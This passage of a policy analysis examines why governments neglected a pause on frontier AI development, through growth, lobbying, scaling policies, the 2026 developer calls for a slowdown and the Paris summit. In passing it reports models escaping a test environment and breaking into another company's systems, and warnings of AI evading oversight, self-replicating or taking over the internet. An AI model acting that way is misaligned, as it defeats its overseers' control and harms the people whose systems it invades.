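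The benefits of continuing are also easier to see than those of stopping, because investment appears in the next quarter's statistics, while no statistic records a catastrophe that a pause prevented. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, with investment in computers and related equipment up 37.4%. Donald Trump told reporters that the country was doing "unbelievably well". Few voters would have asked how much of the equipment was imported, or noticed that housing investment had fallen by 3.3%.

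Politicians also have reason to fear the end of a boom, even one that has added little. In Furman's model, if the construction stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Few governments would choose such a slowdown, although Furman described it as nothing like a recession.

Evidence that AI has produced small economic gains so far therefore does little to weaken the explanation that governments neglected a pause for the sake of growth. It matters more for judging whether they were right.

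### What a training pause would put at risk

During a pause on training new models, hospitals, banks and software companies could keep using existing ones and find new uses for them. If most firms have barely begun to use AI, much of the economic gain over the next few years could come from these models.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AI would add *g* percentage points a year to economic growth, a share *s* of that gain depends on new models, and training stops for *P* years. Output afterwards is lower than it would have been by about

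*s* × *g* × *P*

When the British government launched the Action Plan, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. At that rate, a six-month pause would leave output 0.75% lower than otherwise if the whole gain depended on new models, and just under 0.4% lower if half of it came from wider use of existing models. The country would still get the gains, but some would arrive six months late.

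Governments could fairly object that *s* may be large. Models in 2026 can do software tasks that 2023 models could not, and some businesses will adopt AI only when it becomes more capable. Investors have also paid for data centres and shares because they expected better models. A pause could therefore trigger part of the fall that Furman simulated, although companies would still need many of the data centres to run existing models. A long or indefinite moratorium would cost far more than a six-month halt, because the loss grows with *P*.

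Even with *s* at its maximum, growth alone is not a decisive argument against a short pause. If a catastrophe would destroy the entire economy, a government that cared only about expected output should accept a guaranteed loss of 0.75% if the pause lowered the probability of that catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points over the same period. Nobody knows whether a six-month pause would do that. Many supporters of a pause think the danger is great enough to make it plausible, while a minister who considers the danger negligible would reject even a tiny loss.

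The growth explanation therefore works only if officials also thought a catastrophe very unlikely or left it out of the comparison. The British assessment fits the second possibility, since it described the existential risk in one section but left it out of the totals used to compare the options. If the totals had included even a rough figure for that risk, the same concern for prosperity might have been a reason to consider a pause.

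A government thinking carefully about growth should also have distinguished between limits on training and limits on use, since a short halt to training would probably harm growth less than broad restrictions on existing products. The British assessment considered bans on certain uses but did not list a limit on training. This suggests that officials more likely took continued development for granted than rejected a pause because of its economic cost.

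### A costly law in Europe

The European Union also wanted growth, but it passed the AI Act in 2024 after years of warnings about the expense. In one survey that the British department cited, 51% of start-ups feared that the law would slow innovation. So a government that prioritizes growth can still impose costs on AI companies.

European officials had economic reasons for the law too. According to the British assessment, they hoped to give companies one set of rules across all member states and to see other countries adopt those rules as a global standard. They also expected the reduction in harm to offset some of the cost. A costly law can therefore be part of a growth strategy if lawmakers believe it will enlarge the market or make customers more confident.

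During the negotiations, legislators added duties for developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't limit the size of the models they train. Legislators could have based a cap on training compute, but they used it to decide which developers had to take precautions.

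Governments may accept rules that shape a growing market but not rules that stop it from growing. This interpretation fits both the British preference for light regulation and the European preference for heavier regulation, but almost any law short of a halt would also fit it. The displacement claim also predicts safeguards without a stop, although the Commission had proposed the original law more than two years before the first scaling policy. The European case does show that the expected cost to companies was not enough by itself to keep a measure off the agenda.

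Britain's response to a proposed moratorium is a partial test of the other prediction, that a growth-minded government would resist even a worldwide pause. The international moratorium that the House of Lords debated in January 2026 would have bound Britain's rivals too, yet the minister answered by citing her government's ambition to lead in AI. The desire for growth explains that answer better than fear of falling behind does, because Britain would not fall behind rivals that had also paused. But she may have doubted that a moratorium could bind every country, in which case her answer doesn't show how her government would treat one that could.

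## Industry lobbying

A government that wants economic growth has good reason to listen to the companies that promise it. The lobbying explanation is that these companies also used money and access to officials to keep binding limits on AI off the agenda. "Lobbying" covers four different things here, and each needs its own evidence.

| | What it means | Where a researcher could look |
|---|---|---|
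| Activity | Companies pay lobbyists, fund campaigns and write to officials | Spending disclosures, election filings |
| Access | Officials meet companies more often than they meet other people | Registers of meetings, lists of people consulted |
| Agenda-setting | Companies affect which problems and options officials consider | Drafts, consultation papers, borrowed wording |
| Influence | The government acts differently from how it would have acted without the companies | A comparison with what it would otherwise have done |

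A company can spend heavily on lobbying without getting meetings, or meet officials regularly without influencing policy. Only influence would explain why governments neglected a pause, and it is harder to observe than spending or meetings. Companies also have no need to lobby against a proposal that no official has taken up, so the absence of a pause from their lobbying disclosures would not show whether they had kept it off the agenda or had nothing to do with its neglect.

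### What policy experts saw

Most lobbying happens in private, so *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with people who had observed it. Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with think-tank staff in the European Union and Britain. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time. Two colleagues then sorted the answers independently and rarely disagreed.

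| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards certain problems, standards or solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Hold meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund and shape university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
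| Media capture | Shape press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give campaign money, or perks such as speaking invitations | 4 |

These numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up and don't measure how much it changed policy. The list may also have prompted some answers, and lobbyists might have ranked the channels differently. Still, the experts thought that shaping the questions officials ask mattered more than giving them money. The lobbying explanation needs this to be true if it is to explain why a pause was never listed as an option.

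Most of the interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues define capture as policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. The interviewees worried mainly about weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older fear that large companies would use regulation to shut out smaller rivals.

Wei and colleagues also collected evidence of unequal access. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and the number of such lobbyists had risen by 120% in a year. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year were with industry. One interviewee said elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. In Britain, the consultants who estimated the cost of AI regulation for the government in 2023 spoke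 mostly to AI companies.

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news coverage of large international AI events instead of interviews. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, many familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. This method has the opposite weakness to Wei's, because it can include only what journalists noticed.

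### What AI companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. That was 61% more than a year earlier. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

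Older technology companies spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* ("AI giants pour out money on lobbying"). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a first-quarter total of $20 million for 11 technology companies and their trade associations. These sums cover lobbying on all subjects, from data centres to antitrust, so they don't show how much, if any, was spent opposing a pause.

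The AI industry spends much more on elections than on lobbying. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the November 2026 midterm elections. Much of this money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not co-ordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

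Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards, but neither network sought a pause.

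### Why spending does not measure influence

Totals for "AI industry spending" can mislead because the two AI networks spent much of their money opposing each other. They spent the most on a Democratic primary for Congress in June, in which Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race, which is slightly less than Stan's figures imply.

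Election results are no better as a measure, because donors can back candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI groups, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

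Companies may also spend more because they are losing. POGO linked the third-quarter rise in lobbying to public criticism and the prospect of tighter rules. If companies lobby hardest when officials are about to regulate them, high spending could coincide with strict laws even where lobbying had weakened them. But a group with $100 million can frighten a politician without spending any of it. White thinks much of the crypto groups' power in Congress came from this fear, and that their losses in November reduced it.

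The Campaign Legal Center was more confident, writing that the AI industry's early gifts to Donald Trump's inauguration and causes had brought clear "returns" in policy. That may be right, but Trump had his own reasons to favour light regulation, and a donor may give to a politician who already agrees with him. The centre campaigns for limits on political money, and it is quick to infer influence from the fact that donors got the policies they wanted. Stan also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the opposite view in October, saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

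A bigger problem for this explanation is that British ministers were already avoiding the subject of a pause in April 2023, more than two years before the first big AI super PAC existed. The recent spending therefore cannot have started the neglect, though it might have helped to sustain it.

### Changing a legal text in Europe

Lobbying influence is easier to detect when a company asks for particular wording and the wording then changes. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper on the draft AI Act. TIME magazine obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and reported on it in June 2023. Legislators had been considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with heavy duties. OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The version the European Parliament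 approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

The sequence of events fits well with OpenAI having influenced the wording, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on developers, and some legislators may have agreed with the argument on its merits. The case is therefore good evidence that the industry got wording it wanted, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's paper was the reason.

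Other companies kept lobbying during the negotiations. One of Wei's interviewees described attempts to write a broad exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing-power thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two others independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Companies influenced the law that passed in 2024, but it still placed duties on the developers of the most capable models.

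None of these disputes concerned a halt to training. OpenAI wrote its paper six months before the Future of Life Institute published its letter, and the later arguments were about which developers should have which duties. The European record is evidence that companies can get a clause changed, but not that they removed a pause, because no draft contained one.

### Scaling policies as an instrument of lobbying

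A company that wants to avoid binding limits can oppose them directly or offer officials an alternative that makes the limits seem unnecessary. Responsible scaling policies may have been such an alternative. If so, framing the issue around them was a lobbying technique, and the claim that they displaced a pause describes how the lobbying worked.

Wei and colleagues give some support to this idea. They count it as agenda-setting when companies promote their own standards as a starting point for regulation, and their first example is Anthropic's 2023 policy. An executive at an American think tank told Wei that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. Another think-tank leader thought they were meant to persuade policymakers that companies were building the technology thoughtfully. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting of this kind is not always harmful and that self-regulation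 can often be beneficial.

Anthropic's policy would have the same effect on officials if the company had written it purely for safety, so only evidence about the companies' aims can show whether displacing a pause was a form of lobbying.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so early laws might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore asked only for transparency, meaning that developers should publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Amodei said that these measures were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible".

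Anthropic's support for transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois fits his account, but it also fits a less flattering one. A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. A law that requires developers to publish a safety framework adds little cost for a company that has already published one.

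Anthropic's later proposals are harder to explain if its only aim was to avoid binding limits. In the same essay, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of any model above a set computing threshold, and for government power to block the release of dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his ideas as going far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington. But he proposed them almost three years after the first scaling policy, and they covered release, not training, so they are only modest evidence of what Anthropic wanted in 2023.

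Internal documents from that year would be much better evidence. A memo that recommended a scaling policy because it would make legislation less likely would support both the lobbying explanation and the displacement claim. Notes of a meeting in which a lobbyist cited such a policy as a reason to drop a bill would do the same.

Lobbying and competition with China overlap as explanations. Wei's interviewees said that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an arms race with China. If officials learned that argument from companies, some of their apparent fear of China is also a result of lobbying.

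### The developers ask for a slower pace

For three years companies and governments mostly agreed that development should continue, so it was hard to tell whether governments were following the companies or their own judgement. In the summer of 2026 the heads of several leading developers began to ask for something other than continued development.

On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, published an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, and Marina Favaro, who leads the institute. They warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors without human help, and argued that developers and governments should have a way to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced work if needed. Quartz reported that Clark told CNN he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

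Clark and Favaro wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. They did not offer to stop alone, because that would only change which company was in front. Anthropic expected to take part if such a system existed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, no leading developer had explicitly called for a global pause mechanism before.

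On 28 July employees of several competing companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

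The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development.

Amodei went further in a long essay on 12 September, warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to co-ordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He said developers should stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. Since voluntary action by one company would not be enough, he also wanted democratic governments to co-ordinate safety standards and negotiate with China and other authoritarian states.

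He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its internal work, and he asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could co-ordinate on safety. Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Elon Musk of xAI also agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated support, according to Garekar.

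### Washington refuses

Trump told reporters at a golf tournament in Ireland on 13 September that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted the idea of "guardrails" without giving details, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen.

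House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder that day. He said AI needed some safety measures so that it "doesn't run away", and called for one big meeting with industry leaders. But he too did not want the country to lose its edge over China, and he asked people not to panic.

The next day Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the fears were a hoax. On social media, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", evidently taking such calls as a reason to doubt them.

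Johnson was more definite on 15 September. "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," he told reporters, because the United States would lose its edge to China. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that he also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI. He favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers. On slowing down, he said companies "can self-regulate" and should do so if they wanted to.

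### The antitrust waiver

Johnson's advice was sound for a company acting alone, but the developers wanted to act together, which is risky under American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a co-ordinated pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

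The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. If each decides separately to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a contract with a shared auditor that tests models and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement but could still look like a joint restraint. A formal agreement carries the greatest risk. The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

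Safety might not be an adequate defence. Felstead cites a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. Since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at a stated level of capability.

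David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote on 13 September that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", and told the developers to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down. Altman supported Amodei's call, but he also thought safety work need not wait for a waiver. The legal worry had some basis, however. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, the Associated Press reported, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

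Officials who told the companies to slow down by themselves therefore did not mention an obstacle that only government could remove. Neither Trump nor Johnson took up the waiver in these remarks, which suggests that they were not looking for a way to help, since it would have been a small concession that forced no company to stop.

### Whose requests did the government follow?

The simplest view of lobbying, that governments do what the leading developers ask, explains this case poorly. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI made their request in public, two of their best-known peers backed them, and the president dismissed it within a day. They also had access, since Altman had already raised the subject at the White House.

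A defender of the lobbying explanation could answer that the industry was divided. Huang, whose company sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, dismissed the risks as overblown. Sacks had shaped much of the administration's AI policy. Brockman, Altman's colleague, was a major donor to a network that campaigned for light regulation. Perhaps the government followed these people rather than Amodei.

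The timing offers limited support for the lobbying explanation. Trump called Huang a day after refusing a pause, and Stanciuc reported that Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, before Amodei published his essay. Huang and Sacks may well have persuaded him earlier. But almost any decision on AI will please some company, so the explanation can't be proved wrong if a researcher may choose the company afterwards. To test it, the researcher would have to name the influential company beforehand and find its arguments in officials' papers.

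The developers' requests were also conditional. They asked for an option in June, tools in July and a joint slowdown in September, and none of them asked Washington to order an immediate halt. So the case doesn't show how the government would have responded to a united industry demanding a moratorium. Public essays also differ from private lobbying, and Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Gold reported that AI developers raised antitrust in their lobbying that quarter, which suggests that at least part of the request reached officials through the usual channels. Still, a government that routinely obeyed these companies should have been more willing to grant a mild request than a drastic one.

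Earlier lobbying may have had effects that the companies could not reverse. For years they had told officials that limits on AI would help China, and in September Trump and Johnson gave that reason for refusing. Politicians who have based a policy on an argument may not drop it when the people who gave them the argument change their minds. This explanation is plausible, but politicians had their own reasons to worry about China, and senators objected to a pause on those grounds the day the 2023 letter came out. Evidence that company briefing papers made the argument before officials did would strengthen the case.

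The refusals are also weak evidence on whether companies can prevent a government from acting. Blocking a law is easier than passing one, especially in a divided Congress, so developers who failed to get a slowdown in 2026 might still have been able to stop one in 2023. The September case does rule out the idea that American leaders resisted a slower pace only because the leading developers did.

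### Self-regulation as the answer

Johnson's remarks fit the displacement claim better than Trump's. He cited competition with China as his reason for opposing a moratorium, but he also said companies did not need the government to tell them to slow down, and he proposed auditors and transparency instead. That is close to the scaling-policy framing, which assumes development will continue.

The White House took the same position two weeks later. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made industry self-regulation the official response to a series of safety failures. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves room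 for future laws. Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only a start.

On 12 September, Amodei had offered both outside evaluators and the joint slowdown. The government accepted the evaluators but left out the slowdown. This would be expected if the displacement claim were true, but an administration that wanted to beat China without burdening its companies much would have made the same choice.

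Johnson did not mention a scaling policy, and a conservative politician hardly needed one to believe that businesses can regulate themselves. He also mentioned a moratorium and gave a reason against it, so he rejected the idea rather than overlooking it. His remarks are weak evidence that company safeguards made a refusal easier to defend. They would be much stronger evidence if his staff's notes showed that he had first considered a government limit and then dropped it because the companies already had their own policies.

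## The 2025 Paris summit

By the time American leaders refused a slowdown in 2026, governments had largely stopped discussing extreme dangers at their joint AI summits. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) dates the change to the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit may have helped cause the neglect of a pause by closing the main forum in which states discussed severe risks. It may instead have resulted from existing causes, such as rivalry with China and the desire for growth. Or it may only have made an earlier change visible.

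### What happened in Paris

France replaced "safety" in the summit's title with "action", which in practice meant adopting AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The event was also much larger than its predecessors, with more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, while Britain had limited the Bletchley Park summit to 100 people representing 30 countries. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the European Union.

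Discussion of extreme risks moved to the edges of the programme. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, wrote that participants discussed security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The organisers gave a back room to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of Bletchley. Ó hÉigeartaigh was disappointed because he had wanted Paris to continue Bletchley's work, and this may have affected his account, but CSIS also found that discussion of safety had largely moved to side events.

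On the second day JD Vance, the US vice-president, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", he told the other leaders, in a speech that The Spectator's *Read* reproduced. Reuters listed his objection to restricting AI's development now among his main remarks. This comes close to rejecting a pause, but Vance was mainly attacking European regulation of products and online speech.

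About 60 governments, including China's, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The Americans gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS reported that they disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

The British government said that it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security. Five months later, a minister gave the same two reasons in a letter to a member of the Lords, and also promised AI legislation (Twycross, 2025). Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, said it was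 hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed with. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington and preferred lighter regulation than the EU's.

Neither of Britain's stated reasons for refusing to sign the declaration concerned a pause. If those reasons were sincere, Britain refused because the declaration did too little about the dangers of AI. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A government can evidently hold that view without considering a pause.

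### Four declarations compared

The declarations governments issued at each summit show what they were willing to sign. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Paris text appears in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In New Delhi, 87 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026).

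| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight or replicates without permission | None named; a promise to address risks to "information integrity" | None named; a mention of "potential security aspects" |
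| Thresholds | None | A plan to identify the point at which risks become severe, with proposals before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Commitments by developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety; encouragement to be open about their plans | A "particular responsibility" for safety | Governments "note the voluntary commitments" from earlier summits | Recognition of "industry-led voluntary measures" |
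| Halting development | None | None by governments, only the companies' separate conditional promise | None | None |

Governments did not mention halting development in any of the four texts, even at Bletchley, where they were most worried. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the meeting's purpose as identifying next steps for the "safe development" of the most advanced AI. The same countries that warned of catastrophe also recommended a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The Paris summit dropped severe risks from the summit declarations, but the earlier declarations had never mentioned a pause.

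The plan for thresholds was the closest that governments came to a moratorium at the summits. Ministers in Seoul wanted to define the level at which the risk from a model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". If they had agreed on one, they would then have had to decide what should happen when a developer reached it without adequate safeguards, and one possible answer is that the developer must stop.

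It was still a weak route. Ministers stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals and did not promise to enforce anything. China attended the ministers' session in Seoul but did not join the agreement (MLex, 2024). American politicians' main objection to a pause was that China would not stop, and thresholds that China had not agreed to would not have answered that objection.

Little changed between Paris and New Delhi. Neither summit's declaration emphasised the risks of advanced AI, although The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) groups Paris with the earlier summits that did, and credits India with widening the discussion to development and growth. The New Delhi declaration names no severe risks. Neither does a nearly identical draft from nine days earlier, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), so none were removed between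 that draft and the final text. The final text uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

### The timing problem

British ministers were already avoiding questions about a pause in April 2023, 22 months before the Paris summit, so the summit cannot have started the neglect, but it could have prolonged it. Officials who meet regularly to discuss catastrophic risks have to keep asking what to do about them, and one may eventually propose a halt as the evidence of danger grows. If the meetings turn to investment and skills, officials no longer have to ask that question. This explanation works only if governments were still working on severe risks before the summit and the summit ended that work.

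The surviving papers suggest that the work was fading well before February 2025. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), world leaders already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", a day before their ministers promised proposals on thresholds. French working groups began meeting that June. In November France told other EU governments that the summit would cover public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Its note, the Council of the EU's *AI Action Summit* (2024), lists misinformation, bias and malicious use among the risks of AI but does not mention thresholds or loss of control.

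The declaration also changed in smaller ways during drafting. An early draft included a promise of "clear monitoring" of companies' progress on their voluntary commitments, Hersey reported, but in the final version governments merely "note" the commitments. The drafters also cut a reference to the network of national AI safety institutes. A draft of 30 January, which Transformer's *Leaked* printed in full, already had the weaker wording.

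The date of that change bears on who caused it. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission showed drafts to EU delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January. Trump took office on 20 January. If the promise of monitoring was in the first draft but not the second, American pressure is a plausible cause. If it was missing from both, the organisers probably weakened the text for their own reasons.

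Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the declaration not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the UN several times, so the organisers did not give way on those points. France had left existential risk out of its plans by November, so American demands are not needed to explain why the declaration omits it.

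Vance's speech on 11 February came too late to affect the wording of the declaration, which every EU delegation had approved by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). France had begun to refocus the world's discussion of AI nine months before the speech, though R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for doing so.

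### What would show that Paris sustained the neglect

The best place to look is the work on thresholds between May 2024 and February 2025. If officials drafted proposals and the French organisers refused to put them on the agenda, that would be conclusive evidence that the Paris summit ended the work. If nobody drafted anything after Seoul, the work had already lapsed and the summit only made this noticeable. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, regularly briefed an international steering committee. Its minutes and the papers of the working group on trust in AI should help settle the question.

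A working group's absence from a summit declaration doesn't show that the group has ended. The Paris declaration no longer mentioned the network of safety institutes, but Ó hÉigeartaigh described the network after the summit as still operating under American chairmanship.

Even proof that the Paris summit led governments to abandon the thresholds would explain only why they neglected severe risks. To explain why they neglected a pause, a researcher would also need evidence that some government had meant to use the thresholds to limit development, such as a negotiating brief that proposed a duty to stop.

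There is some evidence that the lack of a forum was not the main obstacle. The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence in September 2026, but Trump still ruled out a slowdown two days later. However, this is only one leader's remark, and a dialogue may take years to change anyone's mind.

### Growth, rivalry and disbelief

If causes other than responsible scaling policies shaped the Paris summit, the most likely one is governments' interest in economic growth. In its May 2025 report to EU governments, the Council of the EU's *AI and follow-up of the AI Action Summit* (2025), France called the summit a diplomatic success "but also an economic one". It praised the event's Business Day and von der Leyen's investment plan, and did not mention safety. The note is short and was written for a meeting of telecoms ministers, who might be expected to care about investment,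 but it is consistent with what Macron emphasised at the time.

EPC's *The Paris Summit* blames the race between the United States and China instead. The race was on people's minds, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model only weeks before. But the French had already chosen the summit's title and topics by then, so DeepSeek explains the mood at the summit better than the agenda. In DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Mark Scott describes politicians in many countries turning from long-term fears to short-term economic gain, which would make the summit one sign of a general change.

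Two decisions that week fit Scott's view. The Commission dropped its proposed law on AI liability within hours of von der Leyen's promise to cut bureaucracy, which suggests that it had already decided to. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A speech at the summit is unlikely to have prompted either decision.

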